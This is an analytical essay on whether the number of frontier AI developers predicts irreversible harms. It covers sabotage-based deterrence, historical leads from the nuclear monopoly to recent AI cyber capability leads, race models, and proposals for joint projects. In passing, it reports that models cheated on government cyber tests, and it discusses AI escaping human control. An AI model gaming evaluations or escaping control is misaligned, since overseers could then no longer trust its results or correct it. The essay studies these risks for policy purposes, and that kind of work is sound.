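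According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the saboteurs could start by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a model, and go on to destroy data centres or chip supplies. The paper cites precedents such as American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. For the system to be stable, each side must be able to see what the other is doing and disrupt it. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to communicate about their limits, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer civilians.

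Wildeford and Delaney object that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, since a country could move towards superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. A commenter who defended the paper suggested a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, and expected this stage to last for months and be visible to rivals. But automation may arrive gradually, as it has at Google DeepMind, where AI writes most of the code while people still guide most of the changes. Rivals could easily disagree about when such a company had crossed the red line.

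Rivals' ability to observe each other's progress is another weak point. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a country can also advance through better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many American officials and developers in January 2025. States might miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. Suppose 10 of 200 large projects are real bids, and intelligence services flag 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the harmless ones. They would flag 9 real bids and 19 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of their alarms would be false.

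The threat of sabotage may also not be credible, because the target could retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that 2018 US nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Suppose a state thinks foreign domination would be half as bad as nuclear war, and that sabotage has a 50 percent chance of preventing it. If domination is otherwise certain, sabotage is worth the risk only when the chance of it leading to nuclear war is below 25 percent. If the state sees only a 40 percent chance that the project would lead to domination, that limit falls to 10 percent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* makes the related point that the enormous stakes and uncertainty would make decisions about deterrence volatile.

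It is also unclear whether sabotage would work for long. The target could rebuild its data centres or move training to other sites, and a developer like Google already has many. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, rivals could only threaten missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance, because progress might come without a sudden jump, rivals might steal the model, and nuclear powers might protect their weapons well enough to keep deterring an attack. The commenter replied that the gap between countries matters more than the absolute level of AI, and that faster progress could turn a short delay into a large gap in capability. The commenter also counted stealing the model's weights as a form of sabotage, because it narrows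 that gap.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue, in reply to critics, that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. MIRI agrees that states are unlikely to sit idle, though it doubts that MAIM would be stable. The threat of sabotage is most believable against a large build-up of chips and power, which rivals can watch for months or years. It offers much less protection against a sudden software advance inside existing data centres.

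## Testing the count against earlier leads

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949, and it never turned that monopoly into lasting dominance. AI has had shorter leads. OpenAI's GPT-4 went unmatched for almost a year, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview led in cyberattack skills for between two weeks and five months, depending on the test. All of these leads ended, but that is weaker evidence about the next lead than it seems.

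### Four years with one nuclear power

The United States was the only nuclear power for 49 months, from its first test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The count was one throughout, but the American stockpile was tiny for most of that time.

| Year | US bombs, official | US bombs, older estimate | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
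| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |

The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*. The higher estimates appear in older series, such as the one Gartner used in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The Soviet figures are from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

The size of the U.S. nuclear stockpile was secret. In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the Atomic Energy Act, complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five, fifty or five hundred bombs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Every official figure for 1946 to 1951 falls within that range. An outsider could know that the United States was the only nuclear power and still have no idea how strong it was.

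The bombs were also hard to use. They weighed over five tons, and the military normally kept them in pieces that took a trained crew almost a day to assemble, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare. Norris, Cochran and Arkin record that mass production began only in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces had asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. The official count passed 123 in 1949, the year the monopoly ended, and 466 in 1952.

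The United States destroyed two Japanese cities with these few bombs, and the threat of more may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe. But the monopoly did not prevent the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948 or the Soviet blockade of Berlin that year. President Truman sent bombers to Britain during the blockade, but broke it with an airlift. The United States also failed to win Soviet agreement to its 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, which would have stopped the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

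Several things kept the American atomic monopoly from becoming permanent. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in reply to an atomic attack. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Some Americans argued for a preventive war, but the government rejected it. The Soviet government gave its bomb project the highest priority. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which the first Soviet bomb copied closely.

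American intelligence also misjudged how long the US nuclear monopoly would last. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one that August, and the United States learned of it only because its aircraft picked up radioactive particles days later.

The Soviet Union became a check on the United States long before it had a comparable arsenal. In the CNDP series, the United States had 27,387 weapons in 1962 and the Soviet Union had 3,322. Weighted by stockpile, the effective number of nuclear powers was still under 1.3, yet the risk of Soviet retaliation strongly restrained the United States in the Cuban missile crisis that year. By the time the American stockpile peaked in 1967, at 31,255 warheads according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, no arsenal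 could have restored the American nuclear monopoly.

The nuclear case is a doubtful guide to AI. A small nuclear arsenal can deter a large one because a single bomb that gets through destroys a city. A weaker model's cyberattack, however, may fail against a stronger model's defences. A follower in AI might therefore need to come much closer to the leader than the Soviet Union did to the United States.

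A developer with a monopoly on frontier AI would also escape some of the limits the United States faced when only it had atomic bombs. Factories had to make each bomb separately, but a developer can copy a finished model in minutes and run as many copies as its chips allow. A leading developer might also quietly sabotage a rival's computers, whereas the United States could not have used atomic bombs to stop the Soviet project without starting a war. Finally, AI may speed up its own development, which atomic bombs could not do.

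On the other hand, the United States was already the world's strongest state when it gained its nuclear monopoly. An AI company with the same kind of lead would have no army, and a government that has one could seize its offices and chips.

### How long other technology leads lasted

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists strategic technology races in a table, with the years when different states acquired each technology. Dates of first tests, launches and deployments show the lags between the United States and the Soviet Union.

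| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 or 37 months |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
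| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 or February 1962 | Under 1 or 10 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

Two of the lags depend on what counts as catching up. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 got part of its energy from fusion, but the Soviet Union did not test a two-stage design like the American one until November 1955. The first American in space did not reach orbit, and the first to orbit the earth flew nine months later. Lags between AI models also depend on the test chosen.

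The lead also changed hands. The Soviet Union came first in three of the six races, although it had started four years behind with the fission bomb. A lead in one technology did not carry over to the next, partly because both states could pay for several large projects at once.

Bostrom compared lags like these with the time a leading AI project would need to go from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If that took days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had started, but if it took years, several projects would probably be going through it at the same time. By that reasoning, a four-month lead, like the Soviet one in satellites, is harmless in a slow transition but could be decisive in a fast one.

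### GPT-4's year in front

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 to 29 February 2024. The model that overtook it was probably Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which has the latter date in its version name and went on sale four days later. Chinese developers took about 14 months to pass GPT-4.

If lags are measured by release date and the cutoff is six months, OpenAI was the only frontier developer from mid-September 2023 or earlier until the end of February 2024. That period lasted at least five and a half months, the longest with a single frontier developer that the index covers.

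OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 brought it customers and investment, but no power to keep others from catching up. The model could not do AI research on its own, and competitors could buy the chips they needed. The most serious threat to OpenAI came when its own board dismissed Altman in November 2023, which would not have changed a count of developers.

The end date of GPT-4's lead is uncertain. Epoch AI scores the March version at 125.8, with a 90 percent interval from 118.6 to 130.4, and the June version at 121.7. A rival that matched the June version would have caught up with the model many customers were then using, but not with the March version's record score.

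### Mythos Preview and the cyber lead

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It estimated that another company would need six to eighteen months to release a model with similar cyber skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later.

Britain's AI Security Institute compared Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that it later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 and did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking tasks. On this evidence, the lead lasted about two weeks.

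But the institute had tested an early checkpoint, a version saved before Anthropic finished developing the model. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer checkpoint was also the first to finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks and places the version that Anthropic's partners received seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. The early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead.

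Ten attempts are too few to show small differences. A model that succeeds half the time has a 17 percent chance of completing three or fewer of ten attempts, and a 38 percent chance of completing six or more. *Updates on AISI's work* also reports that the AI Security Institute has found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, another reason not to rely on one result. Epoch's combined index is better evidence that GPT-5.5 had not caught up with the released version.

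OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, came much closer. *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (Deutscher, 2026) reported its announcement on 26 June. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on browser code. CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, allows a direct comparison.

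| Model | Developer | CyScenarioBench score | Available by | Months after Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29% | 7 April 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 37% | 9 June 2026 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27% | 26 June 2026 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59% | 4 September 2026 | 4.9 |

The Anthropic scores come from Epoch AI's collection and the OpenAI scores from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch confirmed with Irregular that the scores it collected from different developers were comparable, but Irregular could have changed the test since then. If the test stayed the same, a rival had almost matched Mythos Preview in under three months and clearly passed it in under five. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 both nearly finished The Last Ones in the institute's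 July tests.

Both the CIA in 1949 and Anthropic in 2026 expected their leads to last longer than they did. A leader's estimate of its own lead deserves some suspicion, even when the leader has no reason to exaggerate, since leaders have to guess at everyone else's work.

No Chinese developer is known to have matched Mythos Preview by late July, when Kimi K3 got only a little over halfway through The Last Ones on average. But outsiders see only the models that developers release. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in June, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos said it was quite possible that Chinese developers had very good private models. Similarly, in August 1949, the United States did not know for several days that it was no longer the only nuclear power.

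#### A harder network in December

The AI Security Institute built harder networks after April. The most difficult, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It was meant to test whether a model could find its own way through a network whose security design had been reviewed, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute.

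The institute did not test Mythos Preview on Zero Energy, but it would probably have failed, because GPT-5.6 Sol had come close to it on other tests and never got through Zero Energy. Eight months after Anthropic had a cyber capability that nobody else had, another developer almost certainly had a stronger one.

The institute tested only OpenAI's models, so the result does not show that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic in December. The test was also easier than a real attack. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start.

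#### What Anthropic did with its lead

Anthropic used the lead mainly for defence. Its Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations that would look for flaws in their own software. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations recorded 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 average and 262 percent more in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

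Much of that could have come from the money. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. The model's clearest advantage was in turning known flaws into working attacks, which is a more dangerous skill than finding them.

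Nobody had to check Anthropic during these months, so the case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have managed to. The period when no equal rival could have checked a misuse was short. The US government also exercised some control over the leader, asking Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos Preview and, in June, making it withdraw Mythos 5.

### Whether the number of great powers predicts war

Political scientists have studied a similar question for decades, which is how the number of great powers affects stability. Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that two great powers are safer than several, because each knows whom to watch and neither depends on allies. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964) that several are safer, because each has to divide its attention and a quarrel between any two is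 less likely to escalate.

Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey tested both views in *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965* (1972). They measured each major power's share of six things: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and military personnel. The average of the six was the power's share of capability, s. With N powers, their index of concentration was:

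concentration = √((s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ² − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N))

The sum of squares is the HHI. Its lowest possible value is 1/N, so subtracting 1/N and dividing by the remaining range gives an index that is 0 when all powers are equal and 1 when one power has everything.

They compared concentration with the amount of war in the following years. Greater concentration of capability was followed by less war in the twentieth century but more in the nineteenth. Edward Mansfield's *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (1992) found that wars between major powers started more often at moderate levels of concentration than at either extreme. There were few such wars in those two centuries, and the result depends on the period studied and the shape of the curve a researcher looks for.

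The index is 0.17 for the five American developers' compute at the end of 2025. Treating Google, Anthropic and SpaceX as one developer raises it to 0.35. But the index is a poor substitute for the effective number, because two equal developers score 0, the same as ten equal ones. The index is also undefined when only one developer remains, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

War is also the wrong measure of whether anyone could still stop or undo an act. A dominant state may face few wars because nobody dares to fight it, so a peaceful record under high concentration is consistent with both a benign leader and one that has escaped all checks. This research is mainly useful here as a caution about small samples. If 145 years of data on states did not settle how the number of powers affects war, a few years of data on AI companies cannot establish a safe number of developers.

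### The leads that are missing from the record

Rivals closed all eight leads, six in the technology races and two in the AI cases. But a technology appears in such a list only if a second state eventually acquired it. Only the United States has landed people on the Moon, for example, so that lead has lasted since 1969. A long lead is not necessarily dangerous, though, and this one gave the United States no power over anyone.

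Other leads did become permanent for the people on the losing side. Spanish forces conquered the Aztec capital in 1521 with steel weapons, horses and guns, helped by local allies and smallpox, and no one restored the Aztec state. A list of races between great powers leaves out such cases because the losing state did not survive to compete.

Even if the list were complete, eight leads that ended would not rule out a serious risk of a permanent one. If each lead had a 30 percent chance of becoming permanent, there would still be about a 6 percent chance that all eight would end.

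A second problem is that a permanent lead might leave nobody free to study it. Suppose each lead has either a 1 percent or a 30 percent chance of becoming permanent, and both figures seem equally likely before looking at the record. The eight recoveries favor the 1 percent figure, but they are weaker evidence for it the more often a permanent lead would have prevented anyone from compiling the list.

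| Permanent leads that would leave no one to compile the list | Probability, after eight recoveries, that the risk is 30 percent per lead |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Half | 10% |
| 95 percent | 36% |
| All | 50% |

The eight recoveries would be no evidence if permanent leads always removed the people who would record them, but they would lose little of their value as evidence if this happened half the time.

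This filter was probably weak for the nuclear monopoly. If the United States had kept its monopoly and dominated the world, at least American historians would have written about it, so the Soviet recovery is evidence about that kind of lead. The filter would be much stronger for a regime that used AI to control what people could publish and research. None of the eight leaders could do this, and none had a technology that could extend the lead by improving itself. The record is therefore reasonable evidence that a lead in an ordinary technology tends to close, but much weaker evidence about the kind of lead that the count of developers is meant to warn of.

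## Weighing the case that more developers make some harms harder to undo

Having several strong developers makes it harder for one of them to dominate the rest. It may also push them all to cut corners on safety, and it lets more organisations release something dangerous. Either could do damage as permanent as a dictatorship, so a high count may indicate a lower risk of one irreversible harm but a higher risk of another.

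### Why extra teams can lower safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

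A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra chance of winning is worth s × e. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and then the lower safety costs it something. The cost and the benefit balance at:

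s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win with its present precautions, so it has less to lose by dropping some of them. When e and µ both equal 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving enmity has the same effect on the formula as halving the number of teams.

The result also depends on how much skill matters and on what the teams know. When µ is high, capabilities differ so widely that a team gains little by skimping on safety. The table applies the model's formulas at full enmity.

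| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 10 | Five teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

In one case, extra teams make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a lot, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

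If every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.2 gives an 80 percent risk of disaster and a lead of 0.8 gives 20 percent, whether the leader has one rival or ten. Extra teams raise the risk only because they make it more likely that the second team is close behind.

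Judging by public benchmarks, this last case is the closest to the present situation, although developers can hide unreleased models. It complicates the count because a rival three months behind the leader is a better check than one nine months behind, but also gives the leader more reason to hurry.

### Prizes and closeness

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models developers competing for a commercial prize while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing the best human scientists. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. It accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly disaster rates, by at least:

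N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with N because each developer counts only its own share of the danger. The second grows because each new rival is another company to take business from. With three developers, the threshold is 8.3 percent a month. Under a rule that set one pace for all three, the threshold would be only 0.25 percent, because none could gain on the others.

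| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the transition | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, head start half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

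Gan takes the 75 percent assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the figure were 25 percent instead, a common rule would cut the risk to about 4 percent. Comparing the rows is more useful than looking at the levels. Making a head start half as decisive lowers the risk slightly more than removing one of the three developers does.

The model also assumes that delay gives safety research time to make AI less dangerous. If developers learned nothing by waiting, a slower transition would only prolong the danger, and they would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

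Two developers are enough for a dangerous race. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) both model only two firms. According to Gan's summary of the second paper, the firms keep racing when the risk of disaster is low but stop when it is high, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams are safer when they know less, but they choose only once. Developers that hold back over many months need to see that their rivals are doing the same.

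A developer's place in the race also affects its choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind and responded to their opponent's previous move. On the September 2026 scores, OpenAI was less than a month behind Anthropic. Removing the four other developers inside the six-month line would not have changed that gap.

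The number of rivals may also affect how much the winner gains. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, where the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W and W is the winner's advantage. Suppose racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, and a disaster is worth zero. Racing is then worthwhile even with a 16 percent risk of disaster if W is 1, but only with a risk below about 2 percent if W is 0.2. Rivals that can still check the winner keep W low, so a high count could weaken the motive for racing even as it adds racers. It is unknown which effect is larger.

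Armstrong et al. and Gan both treat a disaster as final for everyone, but other developers might sometimes contain a runaway system. If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. The others would have to contain the failure about three-quarters of the time to bring the risk back down to that of a single developer. Containment would be hard if their models shared the same fault.

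### Releases that nobody can recall

Extra developers can raise the risk even if none of them is racing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. If each member judges the action independently, the most optimistic member's judgment determines whether it happens, and a larger group is more likely to contain someone who is badly wrong. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin brought a few European rabbits to Australia, expecting little harm. Many other people could have done so and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

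If each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly making such a release, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each developer has a 1 percent chance of making such a release, the chance of at least one is 4.9 percent with five developers and 18 percent with twenty. If the 1 percent applies to each year, the chance with five developers rises to about 40 percent over ten years.

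The formula assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent. If they all relied on the same faulty safety test, they would all make the same mistake, and the overall chance would stay at 1 percent however many developers there were. If competition instead doubled each developer's chance to 2 percent, the overall chance for five would be 9.6 percent. Developers may also differ greatly in how careful they are. Four careful ones at 0.1 percent and one careless one at 5 percent give an overall chance of 5.4 percent, nearly all of it from the careless one.

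The right number for this formula also differs from the count of frontier developers. It includes anyone whose model is dangerous enough, even if that model is a year behind the leader. A company that keeps its weights closed faces the decision to release them less often than one that publishes every model's weights, though thieves could still release the closed weights.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share information, vote, or demand a larger apparent benefit before acting. In their example, that benefit should exceed 0.54 times the typical error when two people can act, and 1.0 times when four can.

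*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that people who defied the consensus have done far more good than harm, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this about the past. Bostrom and colleagues' examples include Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. A commenter answers that inventors who held back in the past usually only delayed an invention, whereas some inventions could now decide humanity's future.

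The reply is partly right, because extra developers also make it more likely that somebody exposes a leading developer's secret plan. But exposure only helps if somebody can still respond, whereas a harmful release can do damage even if nothing else goes wrong.

Openness has a similar double effect. In Gan's model, developers that published every capability finding immediately would slow to the pace a common rule would set, since none could get ahead. In practice, developers publish more slowly and less completely, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals and can't be withdrawn.

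### Pauses and agreements

One refusal can spoil a plan that needs everyone's consent. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the UN Security Council as an example. Having more independent developers therefore makes it harder to keep both a pause and a pact not to check one another.

Restraint by one developer achieves much less than an agreement among all of them. If one of Gan's three developers slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the improvement the common rule would bring.

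The results for countries are similar. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the leading country pauses for as long as it can while doing safety research, but the follower keeps racing. The risk of a global catastrophe falls only from 99 to 94 percent. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety advances, the risk falls to 47 percent. A leader that shares its safety research may therefore gain more from a pause than one that keeps it secret.

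The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Its audits might still lead companies to do more safety work. If every developer raised the share of compute it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though they would also race harder. An agreement on the pace of research might also raise competition-law questions, because it would be a deal between competitors.

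Many parties can still agree when they share a concern. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. Those researchers had much less money at stake than AI developers do.

### One project or several

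Merging the developers would end some of the racing. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging them would probably do more harm than good.

A single project would remove most of the competition between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. Some of that competition is useful, since rivals have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research. Pooling Western compute might lengthen the American lead over China and leave time for a pause, or it might prompt China to centralise its own work and speed up.

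It is also uncertain whether one project would be more secure than several. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but its model weights would be a more tempting target.

The clearest drawback of a single project is that it concentrates power. Forethought argues that a single project would face fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and would have less reason to sell its best AI to anyone else. It would also be closer to the government, which would make a power grab from inside easier. Laws could limit the project, but its leaders might ignore them once they had enough power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone planning it.

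Much of the disagreement depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the risk of doom from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10 percent, and accepts that a higher risk could outweigh its concern about concentrated power. Someone who believed Gan's estimate of 75 percent would have good reason to accept more concentration to slow the race. Forethought also says it could be wrong if governments could secure one project but not several, or if regulation failed to restrain the race.

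One intermediate option, which Forethought suggests, is to make the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. This would limit the leader's advantage without merging developers, but it would also keep rivals close behind and give thieves more copies to steal.

### Two designs for a shared project

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a monopoly with several owners. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and other countries, including China, could join. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations. The monopoly would let the project slow down at the most dangerous stage, when even a pause of a few months could be very valuable.

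The plan replaces outside rivals with checks inside the project. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model weights and have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

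These checks could work only if the other founders dared to use them against the United States, which would host half of the compute. MacAskill admits that the United States might refuse to accept the switches, and offers a weaker version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips. Countries outside the project would have no comparable developer to turn to. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the plan, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI safe.

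Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose adding a developer instead. Middle-sized countries would pool their chips, data and researchers to build frontier models that neither Washington nor Beijing could withhold from them. According to the plan, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Members with different interests would also struggle to agree to deny others access to the technology.

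Compute is the plan's main obstacle. It relies partly on five European sites, each with more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027. If each chip equals 2.5 H100s, the five would have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, less than SpaceX's Colossus 2 has today. The chips would come mostly from American companies, so the partnership would find it easier to oppose an American developer than to oppose the American government. If the partnership did get within six months of the frontier, it would raise the count of states from two to three. It would also add another participant to the race, though Abecassis and colleagues hope its commitment to responsible development would attract researchers and push others to compete on safety.

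### Which irreversible harms the count covers

| What could become permanent | What a higher count suggests | What else to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Domination by one developer or the state behind it | Lower risk, if the developers are independent and close enough to respond | Lead in months, compute, count of states |
| A seizure of power inside one developer or country | Little, since rivals elsewhere may be unable to undo it | Who can use the strongest models, and who oversees them |
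| Separate blocs that each entrench their own regime | Little, since the count can stay above one | Whether anyone can still bring about change within each bloc |
| Loss of control over a very capable AI | Possibly higher risk, through racing | Safety work, size of the prize, closeness of the race |
| Release of dangerous weights or methods | Higher risk, unless the developers' errors are closely linked | Everyone able to make the release, including those far behind the frontier |
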